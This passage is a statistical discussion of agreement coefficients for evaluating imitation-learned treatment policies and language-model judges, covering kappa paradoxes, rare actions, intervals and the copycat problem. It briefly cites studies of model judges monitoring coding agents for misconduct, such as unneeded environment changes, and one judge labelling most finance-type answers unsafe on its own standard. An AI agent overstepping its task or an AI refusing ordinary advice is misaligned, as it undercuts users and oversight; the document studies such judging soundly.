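$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1 = 2 \times \text{balanced accuracy} - 1.$$

For Policy B, J is 0.568. It is also the difference between how often B recommends a change when the clinician made one (60%) and how often it does so when the clinician didn't (3.2%).

The **Matthews correlation** is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two sets of choices, with "change" coded as 1 and "continue" as 0. If a and d are the two counts of agreements in the table, and b and c the two counts of disagreements, it is

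$$\frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

For Policy B this is (920 × 30 − 30 × 20)/√(950 × 50 × 940 × 60) = 27,000/51,759 = 0.522.

The table below gives all the values, with Policy A for comparison.

| Measure | Calculation for Policy B | Policy B | Policy A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 950/1,000 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.95 − 0.896)/(1 − 0.896) | 0.519 | 0 |
| Scott's pi | (0.95 − 0.89605)/(1 − 0.89605) | 0.519 | −0.026 |
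| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − 0.05/0.1040 | 0.519 | −0.025 |
| Bennett's S | (0.95 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Gwet's AC1 | (0.95 − 0.10395)/(1 − 0.10395) | 0.944 | 0.947 |
| Bangdiwala's statistic | 847,300/896,000 | 0.946 | 0.950 |
| Recall of "change" | 30/50 | 0.600 | 0 |
| Recall of "continue" | 920/950 | 0.968 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | (0.600 + 0.968)/2 | 0.784 | 0.500 |
| Youden's J | 0.600 + 0.968 − 1 | 0.568 | 0 |
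| Matthews correlation | 27,000/51,759 | 0.522 | 0 by convention |

Policy B's score on the same 1,000 decisions ranges from 0.52 to 0.95 depending on the coefficient, so a "chance-corrected agreement" score cannot be interpreted unless the coefficient is named. S gives both policies the same score, and AC1 scores Policy A slightly higher because of the imbalance between the actions, which the next section examines.

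Kappa, J and the Matthews correlation are close for Policy B because, with two actions, they divide the same quantity by similar denominators. That quantity is the covariance between the clinician's choices and the policy's, which is 0.027. J divides it by the variance of the clinician's choices (0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475), the Matthews correlation by the geometric mean of the clinician's variance and the policy's (0.0518), and kappa by half the disagreement expected by chance (0.052). If the policy recommended changes as often as the clinician made them, the three scores would be identical. They diverge when a policy uses the rare action much more or much less often than the demonstrator does.

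### Is the demonstrator a fellow rater or the reference?

Shankar and Bangdiwala say that agreement with a gold standard shows "validity" and agreement with another rater shows "reliability". Kappa, pi, alpha, S and AC1 suit reliability because they stay the same if the clinician and Policy B change places. J and balanced accuracy suit validity because they need one party to be the reference. Swapping the two parties lowers J from 0.568 to 0.479, because the recalls become shares of B's recommendations instead of shares of the clinician's decisions.

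Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that the kappa family is the wrong tool whenever the reference labels are known to be correct. They study "judges", which are language models or people that label other models' responses, for example as violating a safety policy or not. An evaluator checks each judge against a set of responses with trusted labels. They argue that kappa measures how consistently two sources of labels agree, whereas the evaluator wants to know how accurate the judge is, and that "correcting for chance is irrelevant when the ground truth is known". They add that kappa can fall towards zero when one class is rare, even if the judge labels that class well.

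Their case for J rests on what the judges are for, which is to compare how often different models misbehave. If a share x of a model's responses are violations, a judge will flag a share

$$y = \text{TPR}\cdot x + \text{FPR}\cdot(1 - x),$$

where TPR is the share of violations it flags and FPR the share of acceptable responses it flags by mistake. For two models whose true rates differ by Δx, the measured rates differ by (TPR − FPR)Δx, which is J times the true difference. A judge with a low J shrinks the differences between models.

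One example from Collot and colleagues has 1,000 responses, 83 of them violations. A judge that flagged responses readily caught 63 violations with 133 false alarms, and a more cautious one caught 47 with 69 false alarms. The cautious judge has higher accuracy (90% against 85%) and a higher F1, but lower balanced accuracy (0.75 against 0.81). They don't report kappa for this example, but their counts yield 0.42 for the cautious judge and 0.38 for the other, so ranking by kappa would also have put the cautious judge first. If two models' true violation rates differed by 10 percentage points, the measured gap would be about 6.1 points using the judge with more false alarms and 4.9 using the cautious one.

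They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. In 75.2% of them, selecting by balanced accuracy found the judge that ranked the models best, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulation did not include kappa, so the objection to kappa rests on the argument alone. That argument does not rule out correcting for chance, since J does so by being 0 for every policy that guesses. Unlike kappa, J does not depend on base rates, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same when the base rate changes.

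The argument carries over to imitation when the claim is only that a policy predicts the demonstrator. The recorded action is then the right answer by definition, so per-action recall directly measures success. J also measures how much the policy's rate of recommended changes moves with the clinician's rate. If Policy B keeps its recalls on a ward where the clinician changes treatment on 15% of decisions instead of 5%, its own rate of recommended changes rises from 6% to 11.7%. This 5.7-point rise is J times the clinician's 10-point increase.

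The premise fails for more ambitious claims, because a demonstrator's action is seldom the only right one. *Measurement in Health and Disease* cites a review by Barrett and colleagues (1990) in which a panel judged whether caesarean sections for fetal distress were appropriate. Pairs of members agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of cases. If each member had called 80% of the operations appropriate at random, pairs would have agreed on 68%. When experts differ this much about the same records, treating one clinician's choice as the only correct one counts defensible alternatives as errors.

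This reply weakens the case for balanced accuracy but does not justify using kappa. Kappa does not show which of two raters was right when they disagreed. A high kappa does not show that both were right either, because, as Artstein and Poesio point out, two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. The danger is greater for a learned policy than for a second clinician, who examines the patient independently. The policy learned from the first clinician's decisions and may have copied that clinician's mistakes.

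When the goal is to predict a demonstrator, it is natural to report the recall of each action, adding J or balanced accuracy if the evaluator needs a single number. Kappa suits comparisons between the policy's agreement with the demonstrator and another clinician's agreement with the demonstrator on the same cases. In both situations, publishing the full table of counts lets readers calculate whichever coefficient they think appropriate and see the kinds of error, which no single coefficient shows. Collot and colleagues recommend inspecting the table even when balanced accuracy is the main score.

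### More than two actions

Kappa, pi and alpha need no change for more actions, since their chance terms already add up over all of them. AC1 generalises too. In Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the chance term for K categories is

$$P_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k \bar p_k (1 - \bar p_k),$$

where p̄_k is the pooled rate of category k. This can never exceed 1/K, the chance term of S, so AC1 is always at least as high as S. Of all these coefficients, AC1 assumes the least chance agreement when some actions are much commoner than others.

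Anyone can raise S by adding categories that nobody uses, as Artstein and Poesio warn, following Scott. Suppose clinicians use only five of the 25 possible actions in a sepsis study, and a policy agrees with them 60% of the time. S is 0.58 if all 25 actions count as categories and 0.50 if only those five do.

With more than two actions, balanced accuracy becomes the average recall over all the actions, and J becomes an average of one-against-the-rest values. Because each action has equal weight, a few decisions about a rare action can change balanced accuracy a lot. If clinicians chose one of 25 actions only three times in a test set of 10,000 decisions, matching one more of those three would raise balanced accuracy by 1.3 percentage points and the agreement rate by only 0.01 percentage points. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that rare classes can make the score volatile and suggest different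 weights where that matters. Recall is undefined for an action that the demonstrator never used in the test set, so the evaluator has to say whether the average leaves it out.

### Ordered doses

Ordinary kappa counts a recommendation one dose level away from the clinician's as just as wrong as one at the far end of the scale. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version with partial credit. The evaluator gives each pair of actions j and k a weight w_jk, 0 for a match and larger for more serious disagreements, and compares the average observed weight with the average expected by chance:

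$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{j,k} w_{jk}\, p_{jk}}{\sum_{j,k} w_{jk}\, p_j\, q_k}.$$

Here p_jk is the share of decisions on which the demonstrator chose j and the policy chose k. If every disagreement has a weight of 1, this is ordinary kappa.

In an invented example, a clinician makes 100 decisions about a sedative, choosing no dose 50 times, a low dose 30 times and a high dose 20 times. Policies D and E each choose every option as often as the clinician does, and each agrees with the clinician on 70 decisions. D's 30 errors are all one level off, while E's are all confusions between no dose and a high dose.

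| Weight for being one or two levels off | Policy D | Policy E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (ordinary kappa) | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 1 and 2 (linear) | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| 1 and 4 (quadratic) | 0.75 | 0.02 |

Policies D and E have the same ordinary kappa. With linear weights, D's average error is 0.30 levels and E's is 0.60, against 0.82 expected by chance. With quadratic weights, E is barely better than a shuffled version of itself. Most clinicians would prefer D, and only the weighted scores rate it higher.

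The weights express a judgement about harm, so somebody who knows the drug needs to justify them. Cohen's weighted kappa allows an overdose to weigh more than an equally large underdose. Alpha also accepts distances between actions, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes AC2 as the weighted counterpart of AC1. Artstein and Poesio caution that different distances give different values for the same data, which makes a weighted coefficient hard to interpret on its own. Evaluators can remove the temptation to pick weights that make the policy look better by choosing them before seeing the results and also publishing the unweighted kappa.

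When a policy sets two drugs at once, scoring each drug separately is usually clearer than using a single weighted score. A single score needs a weight for every pair of dose combinations, so someone would have to decide, for example, how serious a litre too much fluid is compared with one step too little vasopressor.

### How much 50 rare cases can show

Policy B's score rests on 1,000 decisions, but its recall for "change" rests on only 50. If those 50 were independent, the standard error of the recall would be

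$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} = 0.069.$$

A rough 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 46% to 74%, so the policy could plausibly find fewer than half of the clinician's changes or nearly three quarters of them. The recall for "continue" is based on 950 decisions and is uncertain by about plus or minus one percentage point. Nearly all the uncertainty in J therefore comes from the rare action, and the interval for J is about 0.43 to 0.70.

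Kappa is no more precise, with an interval of about 0.40 to 0.64 by the usual large-sample formula. Many papers translate kappa into words using a scale by Landis and Koch. On the version Xie reproduces, that interval covers "fair", "moderate" and "substantial". Xie also shows two other popular scales with different boundaries. None of these labels applies to AC1, because its values are not comparable with kappa's, according to the radiology review.

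Intervals can be much wider in small studies. In a study by Zec and colleagues, three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials and agreed on the unit of randomisation 84% of the time, but kappa was 0.04 with a 95% interval from −1 to 1, or from complete disagreement to complete agreement. Almost all the trials fell into one category, so the data contained little information about the other.

Even the interval of 46% to 74% is too narrow for most treatment records, because decisions within one episode are not independent. A policy that misreads a patient at nine o'clock will probably misread the same patient at ten. Suppose the clinician's 50 changes came from 10 patients, five each, and B's successes on the same patient had a correlation of 0.3. The variance would grow by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2, as if there were only about 23 independent changes, and the interval would widen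 to about 40% to 80%.

Resampling whole episodes accounts for this without requiring a guess at the correlation. For a test set of 141 patients, each resample consists of 141 patients drawn at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It includes every decision of each patient drawn, and the coefficient, including its chance term, is recalculated from the resulting table. After about 2,000 resamples, the middle 95% of the coefficients is the interval. A comparison of two policies should score both on the same resamples and use the spread of the difference between their coefficients, because a patient who is hard for one policy is often hard for the other.

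The resampling unit has to be large enough. If a few clinicians made most of the decisions and the claim is about clinicians in general, the method should resample whole clinicians. It also needs a reasonable number of units that contain the rare action. If that action occurs in only a handful of patients, the resamples all draw on the same few cases, and the interval can be too narrow.

The ventilator study shows how much the choice of unit can matter. In Yu and colleagues' test set, the 99.7% agreement is 0.1 percentage points higher than the equal-weights policy's, a difference of about 25 hours of treatment that could come from a single patient. The difference would look secure if the roughly 150,000 steps were independent, because the 99.7% would then be accurate to within about 0.03 points.

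## Read the corrected score when one action dominates: the kappa paradoxes

When one action dominates the record, a policy can agree with the demonstrator nearly all the time and still have a kappa close to 0. In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this as one of two paradoxes of kappa. Statisticians have since proposed several fixes, and researchers still disagree about whether the paradoxes reflect a flaw in kappa.

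### High agreement, low kappa

Suppose two wards each have 100 ventilator patients. On each ward, two clinicians review all 100 and say whether to continue or change each patient's current treatment.

| | Both continue | Only the first continues | Only the second continues | Both change | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward 1 | 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
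| Ward 2 | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 85% | 78% | 0.32 |

Both pairs agree on 85 patients, so the difference in kappa comes entirely from the chance term. With two actions, that term is

$$P_e = \tfrac12 + 2\left(p - \tfrac12\right)\left(q - \tfrac12\right),$$

where p and q are the shares of patients for whom the first and second clinician choose to continue. On Ward 1 these shares are 49% and 46%, so the product is almost zero and chance agreement is about 50%. On Ward 2 they are 90% and 85%, and chance agreement is 0.5 + 2 × 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.78. The first pair gained 35 of the 50 percentage points available above chance, and the second pair gained 7 of 22.

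Kappa falls slowly at first as the cases become less balanced, then sharply. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, a teaching note from 2003, takes two observers who agree on 90 of 100 cases and varies how many of those 90 they both call positive and how many they both call negative. Kappa is 0.80 when the split is 45 and 45, and still 0.76 when it is 65 and 25. Extending the exercise to a split of 85 and 5 gives a kappa of 0.44. A split of 90 and 0 gives −0.05, although the observers still agree on 90% of cases.

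The clinicians on the two wards differ in a way that the agreement rate doesn't show. When the first clinician on Ward 1 wanted a change, the second agreed in 45 of 51 cases. On Ward 2, the second agreed in only 5 of 10.

### Different base rates, higher kappa

The second paradox concerns raters who use the actions at different rates.

| | Both continue | Only the first continues | Only the second continues | Both change | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
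|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward 3 | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 54% | 0.13 |
| Ward 4 | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 60% | 46% | 0.26 |

On Ward 3 the two clinicians continue treatment for 60% and 70% of patients. On Ward 4 they continue it for 60% and 30%, so they differ much more about how often treatment needs changing, yet their kappa is twice as high. Again, only the chance term differs between the wards. Both clinicians on Ward 3 continue treatment for more than half of their patients, which makes the product in the formula positive. On Ward 4 one does so for more than half and the other for less than half, so the product is negative and chance agreement is below one half. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes this behaviour as contrary to what is desired.

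The higher kappa on Ward 4 makes sense because the second clinician's choice depends more on the first clinician's choice there. On Ward 3, the second clinician continues treatment for 75% of the patients for whom the first does, and for 62.5% of the others. On Ward 4, the figures are 42% and 12.5%.

Kappa does penalise different base rates in another way, by limiting how high the score can go. Given their totals, the clinicians on Ward 4 could agree on at most 70 patients, for a kappa of 0.44. Those on Ward 3 could agree on at most 90, for a kappa of 0.78. Kappa is limited in the same way when a learned policy recommends changes far more often than the demonstrator.

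### Three repairs

Cicchetti and Feinstein's own remedy was to report agreement separately for each action. For "change", this is twice the number of cases in which both raters chose it, divided by the sum of their two totals, which is the same as F1. On Ward 2 it is 10/25 = 40% for "change" and 160/175 = 91% for "continue", so most of the overall agreement comes from "continue".

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin (1993) separated the two influences on kappa. Their prevalence index, PI, is the difference between the two agreement counts divided by the number of cases. Their bias index, BI, is the same calculation for the two disagreement counts. With two actions, kappa can be rewritten as

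$$\kappa = \frac{2P_o - 1 - \mathrm{PI}^2 + \mathrm{BI}^2}{1 - \mathrm{PI}^2 + \mathrm{BI}^2}.$$

For a given agreement rate, a larger prevalence index lowers kappa and a larger bias index raises it. Ward 3 has a prevalence index of 0.30 and a bias index of −0.10. Ward 4 has the same two values swapped, and this swap produces the second paradox. When both indices are 0, kappa equals 2P_o − 1, which is called the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa. Byrt and colleagues suggested reporting the two indices along with kappa, but Shankar and Bangdiwala note that researchers often don't report several indices together.

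The third repair is Gwet's AC1, which replaces kappa's chance term with one that shrinks as the actions become less balanced.

| | Kappa | Agreement on "continue" | Agreement on "change" | Adjusted kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward 1 | 0.70 | 84% | 86% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ward 2 | 0.32 | 91% | 40% | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Ward 3 | 0.13 | 69% | 43% | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Ward 4 | 0.26 | 56% | 64% | 0.20 | 0.21 |

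Both single-number repairs remove the paradoxes in these tables. The adjusted kappa gives equal scores to pairs with equal agreement. AC1 reverses both of kappa's rankings, placing Ward 2 above Ward 1 and Ward 3 above Ward 4.

### The repairs applied to Policies A and B

In the running example of 1,000 ventilator decisions, Policy A always recommends continuing treatment. Policy B recommends 30 of the clinician's 50 changes, plus 30 changes the clinician did not make. A third policy, Policy F, recommends 50 changes, all for patients whose treatment the clinician continued.

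| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.52 | −0.05 |
| Adjusted kappa | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | 0.947 | 0.944 | 0.890 |
| Agreement on "continue" | 97.4% | 97.4% | 94.7% |
| Agreement on "change" | 0% | 54.5% | 0% |

Neither single-number repair scores B higher than A, and AC1 gives 0.89 to Policy F, which is wrong every time it recommends a change. Correcting the agreement rate was meant to stop policies from earning credit for repeating the common action, but both repairs restore that credit.

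Separate agreement works better. It exposes A and F immediately if the evaluator reports the figure for the rare action. But like any F1 score, it is above 0 even when the policy matches the demonstrator only by chance.

Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in AC1 while studying software that detects seizures in newborns' brain recordings (*Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing of Automated Neonatal Seizure*). They generated artificial labels with ratios of non-seizure to seizure samples ranging from 1:1 to 50:1. They then turned a growing share of the seizure samples into misses and added an equal number of false alarms, which kept the total number of samples labelled as seizure constant.

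With balanced labels, kappa and AC1 both fell from 1 to −1 as the errors increased. At a class ratio of 50:1, kappa still fell from 1 to about 0, but AC1 hardly changed. Kljajic and colleagues report that AC1's range narrows sharply beyond a ratio of about 10:1, and that AC1 then stays above 0.9 even if the labels miss every seizure sample.

That threshold seems too low. In their design, missing every seizure sample gives an AC1 of 0.78 at 10:1, rising past 0.9 only at about 21:1 and reaching 0.96 at 50:1. The collapse happens more gradually than their description suggests. The ventilator record has a ratio of 19:1, and Policy F is the worst case in their design at that ratio.

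The weakness also affected a test of whether software can stand in for a human expert. The test replaces each expert with the software in turn and measures how much the group's agreement changes. Kljajic and colleagues tried it on simulated groups of 30 accurate and inaccurate raters, using either AC1 or Fleiss' kappa, a relative of kappa for several raters. With balanced labels, both versions of the test distinguished accurate from inaccurate raters with a weighted accuracy of about 99%. With a 25:1 label imbalance, the Fleiss' kappa version scored 96% and 99% in two sets of simulations, while the AC1 version scored 85% and 80%, compared with the 66% that a test would score by passing every rater.

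### Is a low kappa misleading?

The best argument against kappa is that it can change even when the policy recognises the demonstrator's choices equally well. Suppose Policy B has the same recall on every ward, 60% for "change" and 96.8% for "continue". Its kappa can still differ between wards where clinicians change treatment at different rates.

| Share of decisions that are changes | Agreement | Precision for "change" | Kappa | AC1 |
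|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.5% | 16% | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 95.0% | 50% | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| 20% | 89.5% | 83% | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 78.4% | 95% | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Kappas from records with different base rates are not directly comparable, so the third ward's higher kappa does not by itself show that the policy learned much more there than on the first. A fixed scale that labels one kappa "fair" and another "substantial" makes such comparisons more misleading.

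The precision column shows that, on the ward where changes are rarest, about five out of six of the policy's recommended changes contradict the clinician. The policy would be less useful there to anyone who had to act on its recommendations, so part of the fall in kappa is justified, even though AC1 is highest on that ward.

Zec and colleagues argue against kappa and conclude that AC1 might always be appropriate. For the unit of randomisation in the 57 clinical trials, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. They consider the AC1 value plausible because it is in line with the observed agreement.

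One of the three evaluators never used the label "community" (as opposed to "individual"), and the other two used it 4 and 6 times. All three gave the same answer for 48 trials, so the two who used "community" agreed on it for just one trial. The AC1 of 0.88 fairly summarises how often the evaluators gave the same answer, but it gives little evidence of whether they could recognise a trial that randomised communities.

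The same evaluators also classified each trial's design, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.23 and an AC1 of 0.78. Zec and colleagues explain that the evaluators lacked the expertise to distinguish the less common designs from the usual one. If so, the low kappa correctly indicated a real problem with their classifications.

Shankar and Bangdiwala also favour coefficients that stay close to the observed agreement when most cases fall into one category. This is a questionable standard for a chance correction, because the observed agreement itself would meet it perfectly.

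Kappa can still be high when one action dominates, if the raters recognise the rare category. Kljajic and colleagues describe recordings from 51 newborns in which non-seizure samples outnumbered seizure samples by about 50:1. None of the three experts marked a seizure in 97.4% of the samples, and all three did in 1.4%. The experts' Fleiss' kappa was 0.80.

Kappa's critics are right, however, that a kappa near 0 may mean either that a policy can't recognise the rare action or only that the test gave it little or no chance to show that it can. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives an example of the second case. It compared 21 language models, acting as judges of other models' answers, with human labels. One of its benchmarks, RewardBench, consists of pairs in which one answer is better, and the standard loading script always puts that answer in position A, so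 the correct label is always "A". Chance agreement then equals observed agreement, and kappa is 0 for every judge that ever answers anything else, however accurate it is. With the positions randomised, the same 21 judges had kappas between 0.62 and 0.90.

The number of rare cases helps to separate the two explanations. If a policy misses all n of them, and the cases are independent, the highest recall r that remains plausible at the 95% level solves

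$$(1 - r)^n = 0.05.$$

Policy A missed all 50 changes in its test set, so its recall is at most about 6%. A policy that missed the only change in its test set could have a recall as high as 95%. Both might have a kappa of about 0, but only Policy A's result is strong evidence that a policy fails to recognise changes.

### Rare violations and model judges

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* with language models that check coding agents for misconduct. Three people labelled 200 agent runs, with the majority deciding each label, and three models judged the same runs. The questions included whether the agent had failed to read the files it needed or had read others unnecessarily, and whether it had made unnecessary changes to its computing environment, such as installing packages.

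| Judge | Reading files: agreement | Reading files: kappa | Environment: agreement | Environment: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.5% | 0.85 | 92.5% | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0% | 0.08 | 98.0% | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.0% | −0.01 | 74.0% | −0.01 |

Kappa helps answer the first question, because it shows that the two judges with 85% agreement had almost no ability to tell the runs apart. The figures for Gemini 3 Flash imply that the people gave their more common label to roughly 87% of the runs, so a judge that always gave that label would have agreed with them more often than these two judges did.

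For the environment question, Do and colleagues attribute the low kappas mainly to the prevalence paradox. They explain that violations were rare, so a few disagreements about them were enough to push agreement below chance. They also read the judges' reasoning and found that most disagreements occurred in runs with exceptionally long logs.

If the published percentages for kappa and agreement both come from the same 200 runs, only one set of counts fits all three judges. In that set, the people flagged one run, which none of the judges flagged, and the judges flagged 14, 3 and 51 other runs respectively. A judge that never flagged anything would have matched the people on 99.5% of runs, more than any of the three did.

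So the high agreement rates are not evidence that the judges can find environment violations, and because there was only one violation to find, the kappas are only weak evidence that they can't. Kappa also doesn't distinguish the judge with 3 false alarms from the one with 51, since it is −0.01 for both.

The false alarms matter because Do and colleagues use Gemini 3 Flash as the judge for their whole benchmark, where it flags environment violations in up to 53% of runs for one combination of agent, model and task. If the reconstructed counts are right, the human raters confirmed none of the 14 runs it flagged in the check. Attributing the low kappa to the paradox doesn't address these false alarms.

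Even fewer cases can decide the score. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge gives the same verdict on an answer in English and in five translations. One judge's verdicts on whether an answer was a refusal matched 99.89% of the time for 300 answers in regulated fields such as finance, but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.00. One stray verdict among the 1,800 would produce these figures. If the same answer had received that stray verdict in one more language, alpha would have risen to 0.20. Another judge gave the same verdict every time, so its verdicts matched 100% of the time, but alpha was undefined because no disagreement would be expected by chance.

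The same study has a similar alpha with a very different cause, which is that the judges applied different standards. When six judges assessed whether the English answers in those fields were safe, they matched 74% of the time and alpha was −0.04. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, called most of the answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting raw and corrected agreement together. A reader given only the corrected scores could not tell these two results apart, because those scores are almost the same, while the raw ones differ by 26 percentage points.

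Checking that both scores cover the same cases is also worthwhile before blaming a low kappa on base rates. Norman and colleagues found that exact agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the human labels 84.9% of the time and had a kappa of 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to balance among the three labels (prefer answer A, prefer answer B or tie), which they argue raises chance agreement.

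In fact balance lowers it. If both parties use three labels equally often, chance agreement is one third, the lowest it can be when their base rates match. The gap between the agreement rate and kappa is

$$P_o - \kappa = \frac{P_e}{1 - P_e}\,(1 - P_o),$$

so with chance agreement of one third, 84.9% agreement would give a gap of about 7.6 points and a kappa of 0.77. A kappa of 0.511 would require chance agreement of about 0.69, which suggests that one label was much commoner than the others. RewardBench points the same way: randomising the positions balanced its labels, and it has the smallest average gap of the three benchmarks, at about 10 points.

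The 34-point gap between exact agreement and kappa may have a simpler explanation than skewed labels. Norman and colleagues leave out comparisons that people called a tie when they compute exact agreement, but they appear to keep them when they compute kappa, so the two figures may describe different sets of comparisons. If they do, and the three labels are balanced, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to 67% agreement on all the comparisons. About 17 points of the gap would then come from dropping the ties and about 16 from correcting for chance. The full table of counts would show whether this explanation is right.

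### What to report

That table is the most useful thing an evaluator can publish, and it also shows whether a score depends on one case or fifty. A policy with 25 actions needs a large table, but it fits in an appendix or a data file.

The base rates of both parties come next, along with the recall and precision for each action, given as both counts and percentages. Kljajic and colleagues recommend these recalls and precisions for seizure detectors, plus at least one score that uses all four cells of the table, such as the Matthews correlation. A published detector they tested agreed with the reference labels on 94.2% of samples. It found 73.2% of the seizure samples, and 72.7% of the samples it flagged were seizures. A hospital can judge what to expect much better from these last two figures than from the overall agreement.

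The report should also give kappa, with an interval, next to the agreement rate of the best constant policy. The main figures below for the two ventilator policies assume that decisions are independent.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes by the clinician | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Changes recommended by the policy | 0 of 1,000 | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |
| Recall for "change" | 0 of 50 (at most about 6%) | 30 of 50 (46% to 74%) |
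| Precision for "change" | undefined | 30 of 60 (37% to 63%) |
| Recall for "continue" | 950 of 950 | 920 of 950 |
| Precision for "continue" | 950 of 1,000 | 920 of 940 |
| Agreement rate | 95% | 95% |
| Agreement from always continuing | 95% | 95% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.52 (0.40 to 0.64) |

Policy A's kappa has no interval because a policy that always chooses the same action scores 0 in every resample. The uncertainty about such a policy appears in the recall, which is one reason to report the number of rare cases alongside the recall. If the record contains only a handful, describing each one is better than relying on a coefficient.

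An evaluator can also collect more rare cases. The 2003 teaching note advises planning a reliability study with roughly equal numbers of positive and negative cases, and someone testing a learned policy could likewise draw 500 changes and 500 continuations from a larger record. They could then estimate recall for "change" much more accurately. But Policy B's precision would be about 95% on that sample and 50% on the original ward, so the evaluator would need to recalculate precision, agreement and kappa at the ward's real base rate.

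## Check for agreement that kappa does not remove: repeated actions and shared competence

Kappa corrects only for the agreement expected from how often the policy and the demonstrator each use each action across the whole record. Some of the remaining agreement may have little to do with learning from the demonstrator. A demonstrator who does the same thing for hours is easy to match by repetition, and two competent decision-makers will often pick the same action because it is the best one available.

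### Repeating the last action

Suppose a treatment can be on or off. Over 1,000 decisions, a clinician chooses each setting half the time and changes the setting 50 times. A policy that always recommends the clinician's previous setting agrees with the clinician on the other 950 decisions.

| | Policy: on | Policy: off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician: on | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Clinician: off | 25 | 475 | 500 |
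| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.90. Yet the policy uses no information about the patient, and it is wrong at every changepoint (a step where the demonstrator's action differs from the one before). Scott's pi, Gwet's AC1, Youden's J and the Matthews correlation are also 0.90 for this table, so switching to one of them doesn't help.

Policy A from the running example is this same policy, since it always continues the current treatment. Its kappa was 0 because the record listed each decision as "continue" or "change". If the record instead lists the same decisions as "on" or "off", and the two settings are equally common, Policy A's kappa rises to 0.90 although its recommendations are identical. Policy B, which found 30 of the 50 changes, also scores about 0.90 with these labels.

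For two actions, if the demonstrator uses one of them on a share p of steps and switches on a share c, the kappa of the repeating policy is

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{c}{2p(1-p)}.$$

Recording decisions more often lowers c and so raises kappa. If a clinician uses both settings equally often and switches once a day, the repeating policy has a kappa of 0.92 with hourly decisions and 0.99 with a decision every ten minutes.

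The learned policy in the ventilator study matched doctors on 99.7% of ten-minute steps, which leaves about three disagreements in an average admission of 1,065 steps. If a patient goes on the ventilator once and comes off it once, a policy that repeats the doctors' previous setting at every step would disagree with them only twice. Without the number of switches in the test set, a reader can't tell whether the learned policy did better than repeating the previous setting.

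### The copycat problem

Training can produce such a policy without anyone intending it. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. It arises when designers give a policy a short history of observations, which they do because a single camera frame doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving. For years, researchers had reported that policies with a history sometimes performed worse than policies with one frame. Overfitting didn't explain this, because the policies with a history were better at predicting held-out demonstrations.

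In a recording, a driver waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. A policy that copies the driver's previous action makes one mistake, when the light changes. One step later the recording supplies the driver's new action, and the policy is right again. On the road, the policy copies its own previous action, so if it is braking, it keeps braking and never moves. Hiding the previous action from the policy may not prevent this, because the policy can often infer that action from the last two frames.

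To test whether trained policies behave this way, Wen and colleagues trained imitators on pairs of consecutive observations in six simulated robot-control tasks. They then trained one small network on the imitator's runs and another on the demonstrator's, each to predict an action from only the previous nine. In all six tasks, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the demonstrator's. For a one-legged hopping robot, the prediction error was about 0.0011 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the demonstrator. The more predictable an imitator was relative to its demonstrator, the smaller the share of the demonstrator's reward it tended to earn, though six tasks are few for a correlation. One walking robot fell over because its right knee kept repeating its last movement, and some simulated cheetahs never started to run.

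A follow-up paper by Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, gives three causes:

- The demonstrator's actions are strongly correlated over time, so past actions predict the next one well.
- The training objective rewards prediction, which differs from performing the task, so a policy can score well and act badly.
- A policy that responds to the real reasons for the demonstrator's actions is hard to learn, and makes prediction errors of its own.

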